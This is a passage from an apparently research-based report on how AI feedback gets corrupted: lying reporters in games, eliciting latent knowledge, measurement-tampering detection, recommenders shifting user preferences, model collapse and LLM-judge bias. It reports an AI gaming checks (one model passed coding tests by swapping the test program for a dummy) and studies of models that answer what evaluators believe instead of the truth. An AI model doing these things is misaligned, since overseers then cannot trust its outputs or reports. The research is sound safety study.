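| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | over 99% | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |

The 38% is the most striking figure because, in those games, the reports hadn't flipped and the record matched what the reporter said. When the prompt stated that the reporter was honest, the same model always answered correctly, so it had understood the question.

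Some of the other figures are less reliable. Nik Khah set rules in advance for discounting results, for example when a model scored below 90% even with the answer in the prompt. Read strictly, these rules discount the 58% and both of Llama's figures for honest reporters.

Details unrelated to honesty also affected the results. When nothing had changed, the 72B model's accuracy for honest reporters was 35 percentage points lower if the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest".

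False accusations matter because they lead a system to reject good feedback. Suppose 10 of 100 reporters lie, and a system catches all 10 but also accuses 38% of the honest ones. It would accuse about 34 honest reporters, so more than three quarters of its accusations would be wrong. An assistant that made this many false accusations could discard much of its genuine feedback and end up as badly informed as if it had corrupted the feedback itself.

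But the models often didn't act on their verdicts. In separate prompts, Nik Khah asked which of two new buttons would pay. In games with a lying reporter, the Qwen models usually chose the button the reporter favoured, even when they had correctly called the reporter a liar.

These models date from 2024, and current systems can work through a comparison in writing before they answer. The experiment is evidence that a model can have the right information without using it, but it is weaker evidence of how often current models would make this mistake.

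Outside the game, one record usually isn't enough, because people and systems can mislead selectively. If a share *s* of the reports is false and someone checks ten at random, the chance that all ten pass is (1 − *s*)^10. That is 35% if one report in ten is false, and less than 3% if three in ten are. *SciCheck* (2026) uses the same bound for spot checks on AI training records that a dishonest researcher might have partly made up. Software that looked only at the submitted statistics could barely tell invented records from honest ones.

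### When the system understands its evaluators' mistakes

The player in the two-button game doesn't know whether the reporter is lying. The medical assistant may be better able to tell whether its raters are wrong, because it has read the trial that they haven't seen. If it can tell, its developers are the ones who can't distinguish a good answer from a misleading one.

Developers want to train a system to report what it believes, including about things they can't observe. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the usual contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right.

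*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results on this question. The first concerns *learnable* mistakes, where a system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If evaluators make such mistakes during training, every sufficiently capable agent will give the answer the evaluators believe rather than the one it believes.

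Suppose that, after reading all three trials, the assistant gives the drug a 20% chance of working and predicts a 95% chance that the raters will believe it works. If the assistant gets a point for matching their belief, it will average 0.95 points by dishonestly saying "the drug works" and 0.05 by saying "the drug doesn't work".

Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect. If the raters got the answer wrong at random 30% of the time, the chance that they would believe the drug doesn't work would be:

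0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The honest answer would then earn more. Careless raters are therefore less of a problem here than careful raters who share a predictable false belief.

Friedl and colleagues also show that perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty. If the evaluators are always right in training but would be wrong in some later situation, honest agents and agents that predict the evaluators' verdicts earn the same training scores. A training method that treats equally capable agents alike may produce either kind. Friedl and colleagues don't show that it will usually produce the dishonest kind. A method that examined an agent's internal workings might distinguish the two kinds.

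The theorem about learnable mistakes supports the view that a system can give false answers while keeping an accurate world model. It relies on earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, an agent that performs optimally in every variation of its environment must have learned how that environment works. Such an agent has learned both the truth and the raters' mistake. Real systems fall short of this standard, and one that has only answered a narrow range of questions might learn little beyond what raters say.

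The theorem also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its own score. It therefore covers an assistant that exploits a mistake its raters already make, but not one that causes the mistake by changing what they believe.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a partial remedy. Developers would train a model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. After training, they would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator it saw in training, but developers can't use scores from weaker evaluators to confirm that it does.

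### Looking for tampering inside the model

A model can register tampering without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in the answers of 19 language models while the models were still writing. In every model, the text that followed became more surprising by the model's own predictions. Almost none of the models reported that anyone had interfered, and those that mentioned something odd attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typing error or a joke. Developers who want to find tampering may therefore do better to examine a model's internal activity than to ask the model.

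*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) tests ways to tell a corrupted signal from a changed world. It defines *measurement tampering* as interfering with several measurements at once to make a failure look like a success. In one of its four datasets, short programs simulate a vault that contains a diamond. Three checks test how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their description includes the word "Diamond". One program steals the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock in its place, and rewrites the shininess and description checks so that they always pass.

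All three checks indicate that the diamond is safe, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer. But a model that can predict the checks' results from the program may have to represent what the program did to them. Roger and colleagues trained models to make these predictions and looked for patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguished real successes from fake ones.

The researchers assumed that developers would have some *trusted* examples, simple enough to rule out tampering, and many *untrusted* ones in which tampering might have happened. One technique used cases where some checks pass and others fail, which may mean that somebody tampered with only part of the evidence. They trained a detector to recognize the internal activity in these cases, and then used it on examples where every check passed.

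Some of the new techniques did better than simple baselines on three of the datasets, but none matched a detector trained on the correct answers. On the fourth, where the task was to determine whether programs were correct, none helped much. The models had only 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers had also built the discrepancies into the data, and a system that tampered on its own might leave different traces.

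Other researchers look for unusual activity without needing examples of tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) measures how far a model's activity on harder questions departs from its activity on easy questions that it answered normally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead estimates whether an output depends on the same learned mechanisms as a set of trusted examples.

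All of these methods need examples that people know are free of tampering, much as decoupled feedback needs either a safe state or a limit on how many states are corrupt. If the assistant had already misled the people who chose the trusted examples, the detector would treat the assistant's misleading answers as normal.

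## Whether recommender systems that shape their users still predict them

A recommender system can influence its own feedback without tampering with anything, through a loop with four steps:

1. The system ranks the available items by the user's predicted chance of clicking on them.
2. The user sees only the top of the list.
3. The user clicks on some of these items. The platform records the clicks but gets no evidence of how the user would have responded to everything else.
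4. The developer retrains the system on the new records, and the retrained system produces the next ranking.

Recommendations can strongly influence what people watch. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, put their share of Netflix viewing at about 80%. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that showing a title to the average Netflix user triples the chance that they will watch it. A record that someone watched a film therefore reflects where Netflix displayed the film as well as what the person likes.

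### A better forecast of a different user

Suppose a user shown videos of types A and B side by side would choose A 60% of the time. The system shows this user mostly A for several months, and by the end the user chooses A 95% of the time.

*Log loss* is a score for forecasts, equal to the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability each forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.69.

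| Forecast for A | Log loss if the user chooses A 60% of the time | Log loss if the user chooses A 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 1.23 | 0.20 |

The retrained system is perfectly calibrated and predicts this user much better than before, with the best forecast's log loss falling from 0.67 to 0.20. But its 95% forecast is 35 points too high as an estimate of the user's original preference, and it would have predicted the user's original choices much worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

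The records don't show why the figure rose. The user may have come to like A more, or may be clicking on whatever is at the top. Choosing A 60% of the time means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. If A's prominent position multiplied the odds by about 13, that would explain the whole rise without any change in taste.

The platform could find out by showing A and B side by side again, in random order. If position explains the rise, the user will go back to choosing A 60% of the time. If the user's taste has changed, the figure will stay at 95%, and no new test of this user's choices will recover the 60%. To recover it, the platform would need records from before the change, or data from similar users it had not influenced. Whether the earlier preference should still count is an ethical question.

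### Calibrated on the behaviour it causes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of *performative* predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

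PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it has produced. Retraining it on those data gives the same model again.

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers chosen to match the user above, shows how this works. Let *f* be the forecast that the user will choose A. A higher forecast gives A a better position, so the actual probability is:

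p = 0.6 + 0.3 × (f − 0.5)

A system first forecasts that a user will choose A 50% of the time, but the user chooses it 60% of the time. The system is retrained and forecasts 60%, and the user then chooses A 63% of the time. With further retraining, the user's rate rises to 63.9%, then 64.2%, and the forecast and the rate both settle at about 64.3%.

| Forecast for A | How often the user then chooses A | Mean squared error |
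|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The forecast of 64.3% is stable and calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues point out that stable predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them, not past outcomes. Here the system has moved the user by 4.3 points, and checking its calibration would not reveal this shift.

A forecast of 75% has the lowest error, even though it is 7.5 points too high, because it pushes the user's choices further from an even split and so makes them easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes *learning*, which fits a model to what people do, from *steering*, which changes what they do. A system that moved its forecast from 64.3% to 75% would lower its error by steering, but would become less calibrated.

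Ordinary retraining often leads to stability. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function has a suitable shape and people's behaviour doesn't respond too sharply to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously also become stable. These algorithms only need to do about as well as the best fixed model on average over the long run.

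Calibration is even easier to achieve. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay in a fixed range. But these predictions may be useless. Suppose a forecast of 50% puts a video where exactly half of users click on it, while a forecast of 100% would put it where everyone does. Always forecasting 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who will click, even though always forecasting 100% would be right every time. Perdomo also notes that someone who saw only the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the forecasts had no influence.

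### Simulations of the loop

Feedback loops can mislead a recommender even if nobody's preferences change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. It compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that was given the true value of every item to every user, and averaged the results over ten runs.

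When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect then faded. When they were retrained at every step, all four common kinds of recommender made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, without a matching benefit to users. Users whose choices had become more like their nearest neighbour's also tended to benefit less.

Chaney and colleagues warn that the same loop distorts tests of new recommenders. Records collected under an old recommender reflect what it showed users, so testing on them favours recommenders that resemble it. A recommender may be accurate about the items it shows but wrong about those it never shows, which is a loss even by the platform's own standards.

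*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interest in an item rises after each click and falls each time the user sees the item without clicking. A recommender shows 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Over 30 runs, recommenders that always knew the user's current interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them from clicks. Random recommendations pushed them most slowly. So in this model, knowing the user's current interests exactly makes a recommender shift the user away from their original interests faster.

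A system may also change its users because this improves its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender judged on accuracy can either predict its users better or make them easier to predict. A recommender trained only on its next prediction normally cannot learn to make users easier to predict, because this only helps with later predictions.

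To see what would change this, they simulated a news site and added *population-based training*, in which 20 recommenders train side by side and copies of the most accurate fifth regularly replace the least accurate fifth. This favours anything that raises later accuracy, including changes in users, even though nobody programmed the recommenders to plan ahead.

Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, however, population-based training changed interests more than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and changed them less below that. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the recommenders between groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

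Training a recommender to plan ahead can have a similar effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who choose more predictably under some preferences than others. They scored each recommender by users' preferences at the time and by the preferences those users had started with:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
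|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

By current preferences, the unpenalized long-term recommender did best. By initial preferences, it did worst.

A real platform can't observe initial preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer preferences from simulated records of what users saw and chose. The model correctly ranked the penalized long-term recommender above the unpenalized one, but it scored the unpenalized one at 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08. The correct ranking shows that records can preserve some evidence of an earlier preference, at least when they come from several different recommenders, as these did.

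All the simulations that let preferences change assume that recommendations change them. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would gain from changing its users. The simulations show what can happen, but not how much real platforms change people.

### Experiments on real users

Field experiments have mostly found small effects or none. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one in 2023, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

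Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The switch had no significant effect on which party they identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after switching it off. This may help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. A platform that turned off its recommender to learn what its users previously thought could therefore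 get the wrong answer.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers manipulated YouTube recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", and found only limited effects on polarization. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments are good evidence against rapid changes in political opinion but weak evidence about changes that build up over months.

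Recommenders can also make a temporary influence last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment on a platform's campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from this behaviour and adjusted their feeds, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The recommender treated behaviour prompted by the campaign as evidence of what users liked. This inference may have been partly right, since a campaign can reveal interests that a recommender had missed.

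Better recommenders don't necessarily narrow what people watch, either. Aridor and colleagues studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in 2025. Some received every improvement Netflix made to its recommender during that time, while others kept the old version. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones.

None of these results rules out a narrow taste, such as a preference for one kind of video, changing from 60% to 95% over a year or more. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on platforms tend to be short and depend on what the platforms allow, while simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere.

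### How platforms keep an independent reference

A platform can check its predictions by sometimes showing users items chosen at random. For about two weeks in 2022, Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users, occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without users knowing (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*). The published data include 1,186,059 of these random exposures to 27,285 users, or about 43 each.

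If a user made 43 choices between A and B in random order, the platform could estimate the preference with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish 60% from 95%. But 43 videos spread across many subjects reveal little about one person's taste for any of them, so in practice a platform has to combine data from many users. The pool was also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the same users' ordinary recommendations.

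Showing users random items separates what they like from what the system chose to show them. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) notes that this can reveal interests the recommender has missed. But if months of recommendations have already changed someone's taste, their responses to random videos will reflect the new taste.

To measure influence, a platform can use a *holdout group*, a set of users who don't receive a change that others receive. Comparing the groups reveals only the effects of that change. Netflix's holdout group still had recommendations from the old system, so its users were still exposed to a recommender's influence. Estimating what users would be like without any recommendations would require a group that never had them. Random recommendations may not be a neutral substitute, because they also changed interests in Jiang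 and colleagues' simulation, though slowly.

Surveys let a platform ask users whether they were satisfied instead of inferring it from clicks. But few users answer, so platforms may use a model to predict how the others would. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), for example, count satisfied users of a large video platform this way in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. The predictions depend on real answers but can have errors of their own. And a user whose taste has changed will sincerely report the new taste.

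### Whether firms have a reason to pay for it

These checks cost money and may reduce engagement. Random videos will usually appeal less than recommended ones, and a holdout group misses out on improvements. Gao and colleagues did not disclose, for commercial reasons, how often Kuaishou inserted random videos.

A platform that never tries unfamiliar items will miss some that its users would like. Su and colleagues tested this on a short-video platform with billions of users by reserving some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Ordinary experiments often find that such exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. They miss the benefits partly because both groups of users share the same videos, so the control group can also watch what the other group helps discover.

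Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for instance, 5% of users would explore 5% of the videos. They counted how many videos became popular after leaving the reserved places. Over three months, exploration increased this number by about 50%, whether "popular" meant ten thousand positive responses or ten million. *PIE* (2023) found that showing users exploratory content increased strong connections between users and creators by 0.55%, even when the recommender didn't learn from the users' responses.

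Firms also have a commercial reason to keep holdout groups. Netflix periodically places a small fraction of its members in them to measure its long-term progress on personalization, which testing each change separately might not reveal.

A platform can profit from knowing what its users would watch now if it showed them something else, and whether its latest recommender is better than the last. It has much less to gain from knowing what they would have liked without its influence. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, penalizing the long-term recommender for changing preferences reduced its engagement by about 30%. A platform could therefore use random exposure and short holdouts for years without recording the preferences its users started with.

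## What happens when model output replaces human data and human judges

Recommender systems influence what people click on, but those clicks are still human feedback. Developers of language models can leave people out by training a model on text that other models wrote or by using a model instead of people to grade its answers. This doesn't require tampering with the feedback, but as with forged ratings, the signal no longer comes from people.

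*Synthetic data* is data that a model generated. Researchers usually use *model collapse* to mean that models get worse over several generations when each model trains on the previous model's output.

### The simplest case of collapse

Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to 100 measurements by calculating their mean and variance. The developer then discards the measurements, draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and so on.

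The usual formula for the variance, the *maximum likelihood estimate*, averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too low on average. With *n* measurements per round, the expected variance after *t* rounds is:

expected variance = ((n − 1) / n)^t × original variance

With 100 measurements, an average of 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and in the median run only about 13% remains.

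Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero even if a corrected formula gives an unbiased estimate in every round. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but only because a few runs with enormous variance offset the others.

The mean drifts as well, because each round adds a new sampling error to the errors of earlier rounds. With the maximum likelihood estimate, the mean is typically off by 0.1 of the original standard deviation after the first fit and by 0.8 after 100 rounds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the fitted curve in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem moves ever further from the original because its mean drifts, not because its variance shrinks.

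Rare values disappear first. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays correct, the share of values more than one original standard deviation from the mean falls from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Text models can lose rare facts in a similar way. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare side effect of a drug. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about it, and neither can any later model in the chain. A side effect that one document in a hundred mentions would almost certainly appear in at least one of the new documents.

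### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (word fragments), had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation of the model on that output.

They measured each model's *perplexity* on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Training on real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. It rose again when later generations trained only on generated text, and the paper gives the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the plotted results as showing that perplexity rose early, then levelled off at 12.5%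 to 50% above the first model's.

The generated text became strange. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled paragraph about Revival architecture. The ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with white, blue, red and yellow tails. The later models tended to produce text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

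Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with *beam search*, which looks for highly probable continuations, so it would have left out unusual text even if the model had learned it. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training, performance got only slightly worse.

### Adding synthetic data to human data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They compared *replacing* the old data in each round with *accumulating* old and new data together. For a simple linear model, the error after *n* rounds is:

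- if new data replace old data: c × n
- if data accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here *c* is the error of the first model, which depends on the amount of data and how noisy they are. After 100 rounds, the error is 100*c* with replacement and 1.63*c* with accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds (π²/6)*c*, or about 1.64*c*, however many rounds there are, because the data added in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total, so each round's noise matters less than the last.

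Their experiments with small language models were consistent with this. Replacing the data made each generation worse, while accumulating it kept the error steady or reduced it. The original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that later models stayed close to their starting data, not that they stayed close to human writing. In models that generated pictures of faces, error still rose slowly with accumulation, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

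Accumulation limits the error but doesn't remove it. That takes new human data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that fits a normal distribution to a growing pile of data and can't tell which of the data are synthetic. They prove that its estimates converge on the truth as long as some fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. But convergence can be extremely slow:

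| Synthetic share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the squared error of the mean |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | About 10^15 times as much |
| 100% | The error never falls to zero |

Real text gives some protection even to a developer who can't separate it from synthetic text, but when 99% of the data is synthetic, that protection is useless in practice. A tool that identified the synthetic text would then be very valuable.

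These results also assume that the true distribution never changes. Human text from 2022 can keep a model's knowledge of 2022 from getting worse, but it contains nothing about drug trials that finished in 2026 or what patients want now. As in the earlier tracking example, a model without new measurements falls further behind on anything that changes.

### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

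*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in real data generally doesn't cure collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reassuring results, because the paper compares a mixture with the same total amount of purely real data, and a model can do worse than it would have with all-real data without deteriorating from one generation to the next. The more optimistic proofs also depend on assumptions about how well-behaved the models are. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows with some artificial examples that, without those assumptions, collapse can come arbitrarily fast even when data accumulate.

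*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another, and its result comes closer to the metrologists' idea of traceability. Whether a model collapses depends on where its data ultimately come from. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that generated the data learned only from stable sources, much as a weight used in a factory can be accurate without ever being compared directly with the national standard.

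Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, but they expect models to lose some rare information. They can't say how much or how quickly. An average score could easily hide this loss because rare cases contribute little to it.

### Filtering with a verifier

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They usually discard the worst of it first, and *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued early on that this kind of selection could prevent collapse.

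*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens if this continues for many rounds. In the analysis, a model generates data, a *verifier* (a person or another model) accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. The paper proves that the model converges on whatever the verifier judges to be true, rather than collapsing.

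Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier believes it is 12, and the model starts with an estimate of 5. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier, the estimates go as follows:

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the verifier | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
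| 10 | 11.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Many | 12.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The model improves for six rounds and then gets worse. A developer who checked it only against the verifier would see steady progress throughout.

Yi and colleagues also tried this with a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model ended up nearly as good as one trained directly on all 60,000 (21.2 versus 17.6 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better). Information about real digits had reached the model through the verifier's decisions to accept or reject each image. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or got worse.

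So a verifier can replace human data, but it then becomes the reference, and the model inherits its errors.

### Why mathematics and code are different

In mathematics and programming, the verifier can be close to perfect. A computer can check a proof, or run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Errors in the model that wrote the proof can't carry over to the checker. In the example above, this is like a verifier whose estimate is 10, so the model's estimate gets closer to the truth every round and never overshoots.

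A good checker can also make a model better than its training data. The model can try a problem a thousand times, and if one attempt passes, the developer can train on that attempt. No person has to know the solution or be able to find it.

The advantage is limited to what the check covers. One model described earlier passed its programming tests by replacing the test program with a dummy, and a proof checker doesn't check whether anyone wanted the theorem. The medical assistant's claim about the drug is even harder to check, because that takes a clinical trial, which may last years. Finding out whether patients want the drug requires asking them.

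### Synthetic data on the web and in current models

New web text includes a lot of model output. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. The share was over a third among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It was about 1% for .edu and .gov sites and much higher for .com sites.

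The program also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Missing dates are a bigger problem, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Pew Research Center, which did the study, warns that the figure for recent pages describes dated pages and not the web as a whole.

AI's share is higher among new articles and listicles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cites the firm Graphite's finding that AI wrote 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025.

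Developers also produce synthetic data on purpose, in huge quantities:

- About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) were synthetic. Most of these models trained on 22 trillion tokens in total.
- For the model in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of them came from rephrasing web pages.
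- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes 2.1 trillion new tokens made by applying five prompts to existing web text.

These models work, so heavy use of synthetic data doesn't by itself ruin a model. Verification can't fully explain why they work, because the *K2-Horizon* developers didn't check most of their synthetic mathematics or run most of their synthetic code. They thought strict filtering would remove too much diversity. They treated diversity as the main constraint because synthetic data on this scale easily falls into a few repetitive patterns.

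A better explanation is that much of the synthetic text is rephrased human writing. *BeyondWeb* (2025) contrasts rephrasing existing pages with having a model write new text from its own knowledge, and credits rephrasing with better coverage and more variety. The rephrasing model may introduce mistakes, but the source document still supplies most of the facts.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, to compare web text, model-generated text and mixtures of the two. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text needed only a tenth to a fifth as much training to reach the same accuracy as models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no better than training only on web text. Training only on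 textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch was notably worse, and mixtures containing this material showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict.

Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic data and measured accuracy on existing collections of mostly human text. Their experiment is good evidence that mixing helps, but it can't show what happens after ten rounds.

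Quality filters can also go wrong. After they began training Nemotron 3 Nano, its developers discovered that their automatic quality classifiers had given high scores to uninformative translated documents, including advertisements.

### What keeps an AI judge accurate?

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model which of two answers is better. They use its judgments to compare products and to train other models.

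An AI judge learned from human writing and usually from human ratings, and it may also work from written instructions. All of these connect it to people, but they don't show whether a particular verdict is right. A developer has to check this by comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of people who have examined the same answers carefully.

In an early and encouraging comparison, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, leaving out ties and cases where GPT-4 contradicted itself. The experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

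But the same work found large biases. When two answers were of similar quality, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 also preferred an answer padded with reworded repetition in about 91% of tests, compared with 9% for GPT-4. These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges, but they show that a judge with high average agreement can still make predictable errors.

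Training makes such errors important even if the judge is accurate on average. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers fool the judge into giving them the highest score. If the developer generates 64 answers to a question and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance that at least one fools the judge is 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%, so the judge would pick a wrong answer most of the time.

Bias towards familiar answers is harder to fix than a preference for length. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognizing their own writing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges also favour other models whose mistakes resemble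 their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy, and that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

This is the shared error described earlier, and a panel of several AI judges might not reveal it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

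Good reference answers written by people help model judges grade accurately. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) tested model judges on questions with right and wrong answers, and found that a judge agreed with human experts much less on questions it couldn't answer correctly itself. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person largely fixed this. A weaker judge with good human references agreed with the experts more than a stronger judge with references written by a model.

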